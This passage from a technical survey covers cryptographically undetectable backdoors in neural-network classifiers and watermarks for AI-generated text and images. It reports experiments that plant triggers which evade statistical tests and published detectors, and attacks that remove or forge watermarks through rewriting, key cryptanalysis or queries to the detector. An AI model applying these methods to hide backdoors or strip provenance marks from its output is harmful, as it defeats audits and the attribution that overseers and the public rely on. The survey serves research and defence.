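The attacker starts from the watermarked text and repeatedly asks for a small change, keeping it only if the text is still at least as good as the original. This is a random walk among good responses, and the theorem assumes that it mixes, meaning that after enough steps its position hardly depends on where it began. The final text is then almost independent of the detection key, so the detector accepts it only about as often as it accepts any unrelated text. Any useful watermark must have a low false-alarm rate, so the detector will rarely flag the attacker's final text.

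The attacker does not need the key, the name of the scheme or a model as good as the one under attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging a response is usually no harder than writing it, and that the watermarked model can grade its own output. This is plausible for a school essay but less so for a technical report that the attacker cannot evaluate. Mixing, the condition that small changes quickly connect good responses, is harder to confirm. Two essays may both be excellent while every text halfway between them is incoherent, so small changes might never lead from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues reply that a watermark itself needs many good alternative responses, but having many does not guarantee that small changes connect them quickly.

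Zhang and colleagues attacked three text watermarks, none of them based on pseudorandom codes. A small language model replaced short spans of text written by Llama2-7B, while GPT-3.5 or a reward model checked the quality. The average detection scores, in standard deviations above chance, fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1 and preferred the originals by only 0.07 to 0.09. The attack therefore worked well enough in practice, whether or not the walk fully mixed.

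The impossibility theorem concerns only the removal of watermarks. A watermark can still be sound, which lets a provider promise that human authors will almost never be falsely accused. It can also still be undetectable, so adding it does not lower the quality of the model.

Weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes, remain possible. The theorems on pseudorandom codes cover watermarks of this kind, because they assume that an editor changes a limited number of tokens and sometimes that the changes are random. The random walk exceeds those limits because it continues until little of the original text is left. Zhang and colleagues expect weak watermarks to be useful for keeping generated text out of training data, tracing exact copies, and making cheating and misinformation harder. A detector can still catch a student who pastes in a chatbot's essay or changes a few words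 of it, but probably not one who runs the essay through hundreds of small rewrites.

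## What implementations and cryptanalysis show at practical sizes

An undetectability theorem describes what happens as a security parameter grows, but every real network and watermark has a fixed size. Cryptographers say a fixed-size scheme has b bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ᵇ operations, and designers usually aim for 128 bits. At a billion operations per second, 2²² operations take a few thousandths of a second, 2⁴⁵ take about ten hours, and 2¹²⁸ take far longer than the age of the universe. A proof that an attacker's advantage is "negligible" doesn't establish how many bits of security a scheme has at a given size, so people have to build the schemes and attack them to estimate it.

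### The random-feature backdoor in ordinary Python

In September 2026, a team from Old Dominion University and a US National Security Agency laboratory reported building Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature backdoor with the standard Python numerical libraries numpy and scipy. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* describes a classifier with 64 inputs and 1,200 random features, trained on 6,000 examples. Ten of the 64 inputs carry the secret key. The backdoored classifier was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean classifier trained on the same data.

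Adding the key to an input changed the classifier's answer in 86.9% of cases, while adding a random false key changed it in 48.9%. Outsiders can therefore easily flip answers by adding random shifts, but the key flips them more reliably.

Under Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, the key should almost always flip the answer, so a flip rate of 86.9% looked too low. The team traced the gap to one parameter. The key's inner product with every weight vector is within about d⁻ᵇ of a half-integer, where d is the number of secret coordinates and b is an exponent that the attacker chooses. The software had used b = 1, the smallest exponent that met one of the theorem's conditions, and this allows an error of 0.1 per feature. Over 1,200 features the errors can add up to about √1,200 × 0.1 = 3.5, enough to outweigh many scores. With b = 3 the figure falls to 0.035, and the real key flipped 99.8% or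 99.9% of answers, depending on how the team drew the weights. False keys still flipped about half.

The proof uses an exponent of at least 10, but the much smaller exponent was enough in practice. With ten secret coordinates, an exponent of 10 would put the inner products within 10⁻¹⁰ of a half-integer, which is finer than ordinary 32-bit weights can represent.

Drawing the weights was the only awkward step. The team first drew Gaussian vectors and discarded those that missed the half-integers. This kept about 20% of them at b = 1, but at b = 3 with 32 or more secret coordinates, it would need ten million to a hundred million draws for one classifier. The team then derived a formula for drawing suitable vectors directly, without discarding any. They conclude that planting this backdoor takes ordinary scientific-computing skill and no cryptographic software. An attacker would still need a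 customer who wants a random-feature classifier.

### Why six passed tests prove little

The team ran six statistical tests on the backdoored model. Two checked whether the weights looked normally distributed, and a third looked for directions of unusual variance. The other three compared the model with a clean one on ordinary inputs, using the distribution of scores, the share of positive answers and the shape of the confidence margins. At the 5% significance level, no test rejected the hypothesis that the models were alike. The result was the same with b = 3.

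These tests miss the pattern because they do not check spacing along the secret direction, where the weight vectors lie on layers about 0.16 apart. A single weight contains only about a third of that component, which reduces the spacing to 0.05, and the other directions add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.95. No test of individual weights could detect such layers at this sample size. The variance along the secret direction is still 1, so it does not reveal them either. Someone who knows the key can see the pattern immediately, because 96% to 100% of the backdoored model's inner products fall within 0.1 of a half-integer, compared with about 20% expected in an honest model.

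The team also ran the tests on pairs of clean models, to rule out that they were too weak to reject anything. Again the tests rejected nothing. This shows that they rarely raise false alarms, but measuring their power would require a model with a known, detectable defect.

A model can pass and still have little protection. The smallest version in the team's experiments, which also passed, hides five secret coordinates among 64. There are about 7.6 million ways to choose the five positions, and for each choice, a grid of roughly a million directions is fine enough to include one that reveals the layers. A single graphics card could check the resulting ten trillion or so candidate keys against the weights within hours.

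Exhaustive search would fail against forty secret coordinates, but lattice algorithms are much faster, and none of the six tests is a lattice algorithm. Raising b from 1 to 3 also makes the hidden pattern easier for these algorithms to find, because it removes noise from the pattern. The attacker therefore has to trade off how reliable the key is against how well it is hidden.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* uses sizes of up to 128 inputs and 40 secret coordinates, chosen for convenience, and warns against reading its results as evidence that these sizes are cryptographically meaningful. It compares the situation to factoring, which is hard in general although small numbers are easy to factor.

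In one of its experiments, the team expected detection to become easier as the secret covered a larger share of the inputs, but found no such trend between 8% and 50%. In Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, however, more secret coordinates mean a larger lattice problem, which should make detection harder. The result is less informative than it seems, because tests that cannot detect the pattern at any size would show no trend in either case.

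### Collisions in a small clothing network

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* includes a demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothes, each 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer of the embedding network is a frozen random matrix that compresses the 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier that reads the network's output identifies the type of garment correctly about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the network can still be useful under the theorem's architectural constraints.

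The backdoor key here is a pattern of +1s and −1s that the first layer nearly cancels. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa added an enlarged copy of it to a picture of an ankle boot. The network placed the result much closer to the original than it placed another ankle boot. They first had to narrow the pictures' range of greys, because adding the pattern to a pure black or white pixel would give an impossible value. Narrowing the range lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

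At this size, the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Ignoring constants, it bounds any auditor's advantage by √(256/784), or 0.57. The guaranteed strength is 2^(784/256)/√(784 × 256), or about 0.02, which is far below the useful minimum of one even before accounting for the later layers.

This is because an honest matrix of this shape contains only mediocre near-cancellations. If the trainer plants one no better than those, adding the key moves the first layer's output by about 40, far less than the 450 or so that a random pattern of +1s and −1s would. But changing a single pixel by one step moves the output by only about 16, so anyone can produce a closer collision without the key. The trainer can plant a much better cancellation, but then the matrix is no longer statistically close to an honest one. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa leave the exact statistical distance for concrete sizes to future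 work.

In a second set of experiments on that trade-off, they planted near-perfect cancellations in single layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs, then ran three collision-finding algorithms without the key. With 30 outputs, applying the key changed the output by 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best algorithm's result changed it by 0.13, about 400 million times as much. The theorem's main factor, 2^(n/m), is only about 10 for this layer.

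The experiments can exceed the theorem because they do not preserve its statistical guarantee. An honest 30-by-100 matrix has a cancellation this good with probability below 10⁻²⁴⁰, so an auditor with unlimited computing power would recognise the planted matrix with near certainty. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa think it plausible that no efficient auditor could, but they have not proved it. As evidence, they report that the rows of a planted matrix pass a standard test of normality. That test examines each row separately and, like the six tests above, is not designed to find a hidden vector.

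The more relevant experiment used LLL, the classic algorithm for finding short lattice vectors. LLL recovers the key if the cancellation is too close to exact, because the key then stands out from every other whole-number vector. In tests with up to 50 inputs and 10 inputs for every 3 outputs, LLL failed when the cancellation was no finer than about 10^(−m/3), where m is the number of outputs. For 15 outputs, that is one part in 100,000. Beyond 50 inputs, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa expect rounding errors to defeat LLL. However, cryptanalysts have stronger lattice algorithms and software that computes with more digits, so LLL's failure is weak evidence that larger layers would resist attack.

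### Pre-trained classifiers and the sparse PCA guarantee

Both constructions so far need a random, untrained first layer. Choudhary and colleagues instead start with a trained image classifier (a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 or a Vision Transformer) and alter only the fully connected layers at the end. Adding a faint, fixed pattern of at most 24 brightness steps out of 255 to any image makes the earlier layers produce an unusual component along a secret direction. The altered layers amplify this component to push the prediction toward the attacker's chosen class.

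Their honest models are the noisy copies of the original classifier described earlier, and their proof reduces sparse PCA to telling these from backdoored networks. This guarantees undetectability only if the amplifying pattern is weak enough compared with the noise. Let θ be the ratio of their variances along the secret direction. The theorem requires θ to be much smaller than

k · √(log d / N)

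where d is the width of the layer, k is the number of non-zero entries in the secret direction and N is the number of altered weight columns.

For the ResNet-18 with ten classes, d is 512, k is 22 and N is 10, so the limit is about 17. The appendix reports values of θ/k from 419 to 1,164 for this architecture, so θ was between about 9,200 and 25,600. Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ/k did not grow systematically with layer width, which is what matters for a statement about infinitely wide layers. But at the sizes they tested, the pattern was hundreds of times too strong for the theorem to apply.

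An auditor who has the original classifier could exploit this easily. The theorem is meant to cover such an auditor, since the proof treats the original weights as known. The auditor can subtract those weights, which leaves ten columns of changes. In units of the noise variance, the noise contributes about 512 to each column's squared length, and the pattern typically contributes more than 9,000. Most of the columns would therefore lie almost along the same line, whereas columns of pure noise in 512 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular to one another.

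The loss of accuracy mentioned earlier also makes some of the backdoored networks detectable. The noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.24 percentage points, so the pattern caused nearly all of the loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the ResNet-18 copies with only noise averaged 86.8% and varied little. The backdoored ones averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, rejecting every network that scores below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored networks and under 1% of those with only noise. The Vision Transformer lost only 0.2 points on the same images, so this test would be of little use there.

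Choudhary and colleagues measured stealth with three published detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the network. The average advantage was 0.12, and the highest was 0.5. One detector, FeatureRE, flagged either nearly all the networks or none of them in every setting, whether backdoored or not. Each figure comes from only ten backdoored and ten honest networks, so random verdicts would often show an apparent advantage of 0.1 to 0.2. Although the detectors did badly, much simpler tests would have done well on some of the same networks.

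The trigger succeeded in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases on CIFAR-10, depending on the architecture, but in only 61% to 75% on a dataset of 43 types of traffic sign, with large differences between runs. Choudhary and colleagues also retrained the final layers on a few hundred clean images. After 20 passes, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 for two of the three architectures. But on photographs of house numbers, its success rate on the ResNet-18 fell from 80% to 3%. Accuracy on ordinary images recovered quickly whether or not the trigger still worked, so a customer could easily believe that retraining had removed the backdoor when it had not.

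Choudhary and colleagues also tested whether the noisy copies are as harmless as the proof assumes. The copies agreed with the originals on 97.2% to nearly 100% of images. The proof's worst-case condition on the decision margin held for almost all images with the Vision Transformer, but for only 77% to 88% with the small convolutional network.

### A learned direction as the secret key

Eggen and colleagues avoid artificial noise by using a direction that the network has already learned. A network that can tell cars from trucks must represent them differently in its internal activations. The team trains a linear classifier to separate the car activations from the truck activations and takes the direction perpendicular to its boundary. They keep only the largest entries of that direction as the secret key.

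The attacker adds an extra linear layer to the network before training it. After training, the attacker multiplies this layer's weights by a matrix that strengthens activations along the key, then merges the layer into the output layer, so the delivered network has the usual architecture. The attacker then searches for a small change to the input image that pushes its activations along the key and over the decision boundary. Unlike Choudhary and colleagues' trigger, this one changes the prediction from one particular class to another.

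The proof assumes that the extra layer's weights are independent Gaussians. In that case, the multiplication gives them exactly the distribution in Goldwasser and colleagues' ReLU backdoor, with extra variance along one sparse direction. Trained weights are not independent, but Eggen and colleagues report that, apart from a few strong directions, they are close enough to independent Gaussians for the method to work. Undetectability remains a conjecture.

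This attack takes its direction from the data, so the hardness of sparse PCA, which concerns a direction chosen at random, does not apply. An auditor who has similar images could compute a boundary for every pair of classes. Without clean networks for comparison, however, the auditor has no standard for how strong each direction should be.

Eggen and colleagues' remaining evidence is empirical. They tested the backdoor in a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on photographs and medical images, and report high attack success rates with a negligible loss of accuracy. The defences included pruning inactive neurons, clipping weights, adding noise to the weights and two methods for reconstructing triggers. None neutralised the backdoor without making the network unusable. Eggen and colleagues also object that Choudhary and colleagues' argument depends on ReLU units, which many newer networks have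 replaced with smoother functions.

### Finding a watermark's secret checks from its public key

The most thorough test of watermarks at practical sizes is *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which attacks Christ and Gunn's parity-check code. It covers the code's use in text, with codewords of up to 2¹⁷ = 131,072 bits, and in Gunn, Zhao and Song's image watermark, with codewords of 2¹⁴ = 16,384 bits. The attacker knows the public encoding key but not the secret parity checks. Christ and Gunn's definition allows such an attacker, but a provider who keeps the encoding key private would not face these attacks in the same form.

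The public key is a matrix with one row for each position in the codeword. If a secret check covers positions 5, 90 and 712, rows 5, 90 and 712 add up to zero modulo 2. Trying every set of three rows in the image scheme would take about 2³⁹ steps. The first attack is a faster, meet-in-the-middle search. It lists sums of rows from the top half of the matrix and sums from the bottom half, then looks for a sum that appears in both lists. This roughly halves the number of bits of security. With seven positions per check, the setting that Gunn, Zhao and Song suggest for cryptographic undetectability, the number of steps falls from 2⁸⁶ to 2⁴⁵.

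The second attack exploits how the software generates keys. In the text scheme, 1% of the matrix rows are random, and each of the others is the sum of a few of these. With three positions per check and the longest codewords, about 1,300 rows are random and each of the others is the sum of two of them. There are only about 860,000 such sums for 130,000 rows, so many rows are bound to be identical. When two rows are identical, the corresponding bits of every codeword are equal except for noise. Anyone can find such pairs in the public key and then check whether the corresponding bits of a text tend to match. The fault is in the key generator, not the hardness assumption, and Wang and colleagues give a slower generator that makes identical rows very unlikely.

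The third attack recovers the random noise in a codeword by repeatedly guessing a set of error-free positions and solving linear equations. With the noise removed, the attacker knows which bits to change to do the most damage.

| Scheme | Positions per check | Nominal security | Finding checks | Duplicate rows | Recovering noise | Errors tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 3 | 39 bits | 2²² | 2²³ | 2⁵⁷ | 21.9% |
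| Image | 7 | 86 bits | 2⁴⁵ | 2⁵⁶ | 2⁴⁹ | 10.9% |
| Text | 3 | 48 bits | 2²¹ | 2²³ | 2⁷² | 26.4% |
| Text | 7 | 107 bits | 2⁵² | 2⁴³ | 2⁷⁴ | 13.7% |
| Text | 14 | 202 bits | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2⁹⁴ | 2⁷³ | 7.4% |

The computation needed to exploit duplicate rows includes searching many providers' keys for a weak one. A single key with seven positions per check would almost certainly have no duplicate rows.

### What the attacks achieved on real models

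Wang and colleagues marked images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 under 128 different keys. With three positions per check, the usual setting in the image paper, the first attack recovered some secret checks from every key, about six on average. Using those checks, it detected 93% of watermarked images with no false positives. The attack on duplicate rows reached 96%. With four positions per check, the first attack worked on 79% of the keys, and only 2.3% had duplicate rows.

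The attacker does not need the provider's exact network to encode the image. When Wang and colleagues substituted the image encoder from Stable Diffusion 2.0, the two attacks recognised 95% and 100% of the watermarks. With the encoder from version 1.5, the attacks recognised 61% and 95%.

Gunn, Zhao and Song trained a neural network to tell watermarked images from ordinary ones, but it failed. A later attack on the same scheme succeeded with about four million operations because it used the structure of the key.

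Wang and colleagues removed the watermark by searching for small pixel changes that reverse the hidden signs. Changes of at most 8 brightness steps per pixel removed it from 67% of 100 images, and changes of at most 16 steps removed it from 96%. The search requires the noise-free codeword, which their released code seems to take from data saved when the image was made. An outsider would first have to recover the codeword, which would take an estimated 2⁵⁷ operations, or several years on one processor core. A well-equipped attacker could do that, but it is a lot of computation for a single picture.

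The text watermark failed even without an attack. Wang and colleagues applied Christ and Gunn's construction to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model writing 1,024 tokens at a time. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 (temperature controls how random the choice of words is), the legitimate detector found no watermarks. At 1.4 it recognised 60% of the texts, but they mixed languages and were hard to read. At 1.8 most texts were close to gibberish. These results show the low-entropy problem described earlier. The attacks did work on the near-gibberish texts. The first recognised 61% of watermarked texts when it used three positions per check and 98% when it used four. Embedders that encode one codeword bit per token instead of 17 or 18 should need less randomness, but Wang and colleagues did not test them.

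### The price of longer checks

Making each check cover more positions defeats the first two attacks but weakens error correction. In the image scheme, reading the codeword back from an unedited picture already gives 7.4% errors. With three positions per check, the detector tolerates 21.9% errors, so edits can flip another 17% of the bits at random. With seven positions, it tolerates 10.9%, so edits can flip only about another 4%. Going from three to seven positions adds 23 bits of security against the first attack but removes most of the watermark's resistance to editing.

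In theory, the number of positions each check covers should grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length, which is 17 for 2¹⁷ bits. After correcting a mistake in Christ and Gunn's formula, Wang and colleagues calculate that each check can cover at most 14 positions if the text code must tolerate the 7.4% error rate measured in images. The image scheme also needs short checks because its method for recovering a hidden message works well only when each check covers a small, fixed number of positions. With that number fixed, an attacker can find all the checks in polynomial time, so the scheme in this form is not undetectable even asymptotically.

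Longer checks do not help against attacks that recover the noise, because the difficulty of these attacks depends mainly on the codeword's length. Wang and colleagues estimate that 128-bit security against them requires a codeword of more than 2²⁴ bits. At 17 bits per token, a single response would need nearly a million tokens. The largest image they considered provides 2¹⁶ bits. They suggest that image watermarks might do better to aim for robustness and give up cryptographic undetectability.

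### When an assumption fails

These results show that particular sizes are too small or that an implementation departed from the theorem. None of them refutes a hardness assumption. A designer can fix a scheme that is too small by making it bigger, if there is room. Someone planting a random-feature backdoor often has plenty of room, since an ordinary photograph contains hundreds of thousands of numbers and the key could be spread over many hundreds of them. A text watermark, however, has to fit into the answer the user asked for. The layer widths in somebody else's network and the strong signal the trigger needs also constrain Choudhary and colleagues' attack.

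An efficient algorithm for Continuous LWE would disprove the assumption behind random-feature backdoors and expose every such backdoor already delivered, and the attacker could not take the models back. The algorithms people would most likely use also find the hidden direction, which is the backdoor key. Any outsider with a copy of the classifier could then use the backdoor, so the bank would have to withdraw the model quickly.

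The collision backdoor would fail differently. Its concealment is statistical, so auditors still could not detect it better than the theorem's bound allows. But the trainer would no longer be the only one able to find collisions. Outsiders could find them too, even in honest networks of the same design, which would make every user of such networks vulnerable.

For a parity-check watermark, an efficient algorithm for learning parity with noise would let people without the key recognise marked content and check whether their edits had removed the mark. The provider could switch codes for new content, but already published content would remain exposed. The provider would also lose the proof that watermarking leaves quality unchanged, although a reader is unlikely to notice a faint correlation between the parities of scattered bits. Soundness would still hold, because it depends on the randomness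 of the key, not on the hardness of any problem.

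## Watermark guarantees when the detector or its key is exposed

The basic soundness and robustness theorems for watermarks assume that whoever writes or edits a text knows nothing about the detection key. Companies are starting to give outsiders more access than these theorems allow for. According to *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026), Google already lets the public query the detector for its SynthID watermark and has announced an interface for bulk queries. Anthropic has announced a detection interface for its text watermark. A detection key can also leak, or a provider can publish it on purpose. In any of these cases, even a detector that nobody has tampered with can help people remove or forge watermarks.

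### What a detector ought to answer

Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, judge detectors against an imaginary ledger, a complete log of every prompt and response. A fixed rule determines from the ledger whether a text counts as the provider's, for example if it matches a logged response in at least 80% of its positions. A watermark is faithful if any efficient user, even one who can query both the chatbot and the detector, has only a negligible probability of finding a text on which the detector and the rule disagree.

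Robustness fails if the detector misses a text that the rule attributes to the provider, and soundness fails if it flags a text that the rule does not. This soundness is stronger than the ordinary kind, which covers only text written independently of the key. Song and Shahabi consider ordinary soundness too narrow, because few people will avoid all contact with watermarked text. Unforgeability covers deliberate false attribution, in which someone uses watermarked text, detector answers or a public key to make new content that the detector accepts.

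The best guarantees known for each kind of access come from different constructions:

| What outsiders have | Undetectability | Soundness for unrelated text | Robustness | Unforgeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked content | Kept | Kept | Kept, for a fixed fraction of substitutions | Does not follow from the other three |
| Yes/no answers from the detector | Kept, apart from what the answers reveal | Kept | Kept, for a fixed fraction of substitutions | Kept, if "new" means far from every genuine output |
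| The secret detection key | Lost | Kept | Kept, for a small fixed fraction of edits | Lost |
| A verification key designed to be public | Lost | Kept | Weak | Kept |

### Edits that depend on earlier outputs

The original robustness theorem for pseudorandom codes assumes that the method of editing is chosen before the key is drawn, so the method cannot depend on the key. But a real user can choose edits after seeing marked responses, which do depend on the key.

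*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) describes a counterexample by Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach. It is a robustly watermarked chatbot, modified to answer without a watermark whenever the prompt itself is watermarked. The old theorem still holds, because someone who has seen no outputs will practically never write a watermarked prompt. But a user can get an unmarked reply with two queries and no editing, by asking for a text and pasting it back in as a prompt.

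A code is adaptively robust if no efficient adversary, even after requesting codewords, can find a permitted edit that makes the decoder fail. Alrabiah and colleagues prove this for a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's parity-check code, even when the adversary has the public encoding key. Many sets of secret checks are consistent with the same encoding key, and the adversary cannot tell which set the provider holds. One can therefore analyze the checks as if the provider drew them after the adversary finished editing.

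The last step is to show that no choice of edits breaks too many of the possible checks. Whichever bits the adversary flips, a random check holds about as often as it would if the same number were flipped at random. With 20% of the bits flipped and three positions per check, about 61% of the checks hold. The argument fails if the adversary knows the actual checks, since they can then defeat the detector by changing a vanishingly small fraction of the bits.

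The modified code tolerates any fraction of flipped bits below one half if the decoder only has to detect the watermark. If the codeword also carries a message, the limit is one quarter, because an adversary can request a codeword that encodes 0 and another that encodes 1. The adversary keeps the bits where the two agree, which is about half of them, and takes half of the remaining bits from each codeword. The resulting string differs from each codeword in about a quarter of its positions, so a decoder that tolerated that many errors would have to return both 0 and 1 for it, which is impossible.

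### Querying the detector

A watermark detector can reveal information about its secret checks even if it only answers yes or no. When a text is near the detection threshold, the answer may depend on exactly which checks an edit breaks, so a user could learn about them by testing many edits.

Alrabiah and colleagues rule this out by comparing the code with an imaginary system that has no secrets. When a user asks for a codeword, the imaginary system returns a fresh random string and stores it. When a user submits a string for decoding, the system returns the message paired with any stored string within a fraction δ of it, or reports no watermark if there is none. A pseudorandom code is ideal if no efficient adversary who can query both the encoder and the decoder can tell the real code from this system. Users could have predicted every answer by comparing their string with the codewords they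 had received, so the answers reveal nothing about the key.

The main obstacle is a decoder that is too robust. If it sometimes accepts strings with more changes than the limit δ allows, its answers differ from the imaginary system's and may depend on the key. To prevent this, the encoder hides a random seed in each codeword along with the message, and uses a secret pseudorandom function to derive all its other random choices from that seed. A decoder that recovers the seed can rebuild the original codeword and count the differences. With 1,000 bits and a limit of 20%, it accepts a string with 199 changes and rejects one with 201, regardless of which checks the changes affect.

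The codeword also contains an authentication tag, a value that only the key holder can compute from the seed and the message. Without the tag, users could combine codewords into new ones. For example, adding three parity-check codewords bit by bit gives a string that resembles none of them but still satisfies more than half of the checks. With the tag, the decoder rejects such strings, so an ideal code is unforgeable as well as robust. The construction works for any δ below one quarter and requires only an adaptively robust code. It covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions.

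Song and Shahabi show that an ideal code gives a faithful watermark for a model that outputs random bits. Ordinary text copies its codeword imperfectly, so the guarantee is looser. Suppose 10% of a response's bits already disagree with the codeword and the decoder tolerates 25%. An editor who doesn't know which bits match the codeword would have to flip about 19% of the response's bits to remove the watermark. An editor who tested single changes near the limit could identify the matching bits and would need to flip only 15%. This knowledge would not help with the next response, which has a new codeword. Forgery is similarly limited, because anything the decoder accepts must be within 25% of a codeword and therefore within 35% of a genuine response.

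No definition can prevent users from checking whether they have edited enough. Even the imaginary system's answers tell them when to stop.

### Batches of queries about images

The number of changed bits is a poor measure of damage to an image. The image watermark of Gunn, Zhao and Song hides each bit in the sign of a number in the diffusion model's starting noise, and a very small change can flip the sign of a number close to zero. If the detector fails once 20% of the signs are wrong, random noise must be about 0.73 times as strong as the starting noise to defeat it. An attacker who knows which numbers are near zero can defeat it with a change less than a tenth as strong as that random noise.

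An earlier defence applies a secret rotation to the starting noise to hide which directions matter from attackers. Its proof covers people who see marked images but cannot query the detector. Lee and Chang show that an attacker who can query the detector can defeat the defence. They estimated the rotation from the detector's answers to one large batch of noisy versions of marked starting noise, without adapting any query to earlier answers. For the noise used by Stable Diffusion 2.1, a list of 16,384 numbers, this took about 268 million queries and 23 hours on five graphics cards. That is more than 3,000 queries a second, far more than a public service would probably allow from one account. But attackers would have to recover the rotation only once, because the same one protects every image. The recovered directions had an average similarity of between 0.87 and 0.99 to the true ones, where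 1 is perfect and a random guess scores about 0.008.

Lee and Chang propose a scheme that adds a one-time rotation for each image:

1. The embedder draws a random label for the image and encodes it with a pseudorandom code in the signs of the first half of the starting noise.
2. It sets the signs of the second half with a secret pseudorandom function of the label.
3. It scrambles the second half with a rotation derived from the label.
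4. It applies a secret long-term rotation to the whole list.

The detector undoes the long-term rotation, decodes the label, undoes the one-time rotation and compares the signs in the second half with the expected ones. The thresholds make the second half almost always fail first as noise increases. The yes/no answer therefore depends on the one-time rotation, which is useless for the next image. The answer reveals almost nothing about the long-term rotation.

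By the theorem, no efficient attacker who sends such batches does noticeably better than someone who adds random noise √2 times as strong. The factor of √2 arises because the attacker may learn which half of the dimensions belongs to which rotation, and concentrating a fixed amount of noise in one half makes it √2 times stronger there. The attacker still cannot aim the noise within that half. In the example above, the attacker would need a change at least 0.51 times as strong as the starting noise, instead of less than 0.1 times.

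In tests, the recovery attack revealed nothing useful about the new long-term rotation. The detector recognised 93 of 100 marked images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 after heavy JPEG compression. A targeted removal attack designed for earlier schemes succeeded about as often as random noise, and both succeeded in 8% of cases at the highest strength tested. The theorem is stronger evidence than this last result, because an attack designed for other schemes was unlikely to do well here.

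The theorem measures changes to the starting noise, not to the pixels, so it does not cover attacks on the neural network that recovers the noise from an image. It also does not cover users who choose each query based on earlier answers. Lee and Chang expect that such a user could probably recover the long-term rotation with enough queries, and that a full solution would have to avoid using a long-term rotation. In the meantime, they suggest limiting the rate of queries, which slows adaptive attacks more than batched ones because each adaptive query has to wait for the previous answer. Ideal pseudorandom codes do cover adaptive queries, but their guarantee depends on the number of flipped signs and ignores how small a change to the noise can flip some of them.

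### When the detection key leaks

Exposing the detection key breaks undetectability. A working detector almost always accepts marked text and almost never accepts unrelated text, so anyone with the key can use it as a distinguisher with an advantage close to 1. The guarantee of unchanged quality largely holds, however, because a reader or benchmark that doesn't use the key still cannot tell marked text from ordinary text.

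Robustness can also survive exposure of the detection key, though not with parity checks. Christ, Golowich and colleagues built the first pseudorandom codes that withstand an adversary who has the key and unlimited computing power. They start from a Reed–Solomon code, in which each codeword lists the values of a low-degree polynomial at many points. For example, two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points, so if each codeword lists ten values, any two codewords differ in at least eight places. A decoder can then correct any three wrong values, whether the errors are random or chosen by someone who knows the whole scheme.

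The secret key only hides this structure, by shuffling the positions and relabelling the symbols. A key holder can undo both, but that leaves an ordinary error-correcting code, whose tolerance does not depend on keeping the key secret. Robustness therefore needs no hardness assumption. The tolerance can come close to that of the original code for substitutions, but it is much smaller for insertions and deletions in text.

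Undetectability to anyone without the key depends on the permuted codes conjecture. Each output is a fresh codeword disguised by the same secret shuffling and relabelling, with noise that replaces a constant fraction of the symbols with random ones. According to the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can distinguish any polynomial number of these outputs from random strings if the code is linear and has a large dual distance. A code has dual distance d if any d − 1 positions of a random codeword are uniformly random. The parity-check code does not have a large dual distance, because each of its secret checks creates a pattern in just a few positions.

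The conjecture is new in this form. Cryptographers had earlier proposed a "toy" version without noise for private database searches, but others broke it and suggested a repaired version in which random symbols are missing. Christ, Golowich and colleagues prove that their conjecture follows from the repaired version. They also prove that if the alphabet has a fixed size, a small number of outputs, proportional to log n, is statistically random. This result supports the conjecture but is far from proving it, because an attacker could collect many more outputs and the version that handles insertions and deletions starts from a large alphabet. If the conjecture were false, the watermark would become visible to outsiders but would be no easier to remove.

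A leaked key still allows forgery because the encoder uses the same key. Anyone with the key can generate new codewords and embed them in new text. Soundness still protects people who write without the key from false positives, but a positive result no longer proves that the text came from the provider.

### Limiting what a key can detect

A provider that has to share detection keys can limit the damage from misuse by restricting them. In *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, a classifier gives every output an attribute, such as its topic. The provider applies a function to the attribute to derive the key for the pseudorandom code. A restricted key computes this function only for permitted attributes, and the function's other values still look random to the key holder.

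For example, a conference could give each area chair a key that works only on papers in that chair's subject. The chair could not distinguish other marked papers from unmarked ones. Restricting keys in this way would also stop a company's compliance team from scanning private drafts, or a stranger from working out which topics someone asks a chatbot about. An area chair could still misuse the key within their subject, for instance by helping an author edit a paper until the watermark disappeared.

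The proof assumes that the classifier's answer changes with only negligible probability between two outputs for the same prompt, or after small edits. Real topic classifiers do not achieve this. For example, a paper on the border between two subjects could easily fall under a different key from the one its area chair holds.

### Signatures that anyone can check

Secret detectors have another problem. Someone who wants to check a medical summary may not want to send it to the provider. If a court has to decide whether a company's chatbot wrote a harmful text, the company should not be the only one able to run the test. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, therefore embed a digital signature in the text, which anyone can check with a public key:

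1. The model writes a short opening of ℓ tokens in the ordinary way.
2. The provider hashes the opening, signs the hash and encodes the signature with an error-correcting code. Combining the result with a second hash of the opening makes its bits look random.
3. For each bit, the model generates a further block of ℓ tokens, and tries again until the block hashes to that bit.

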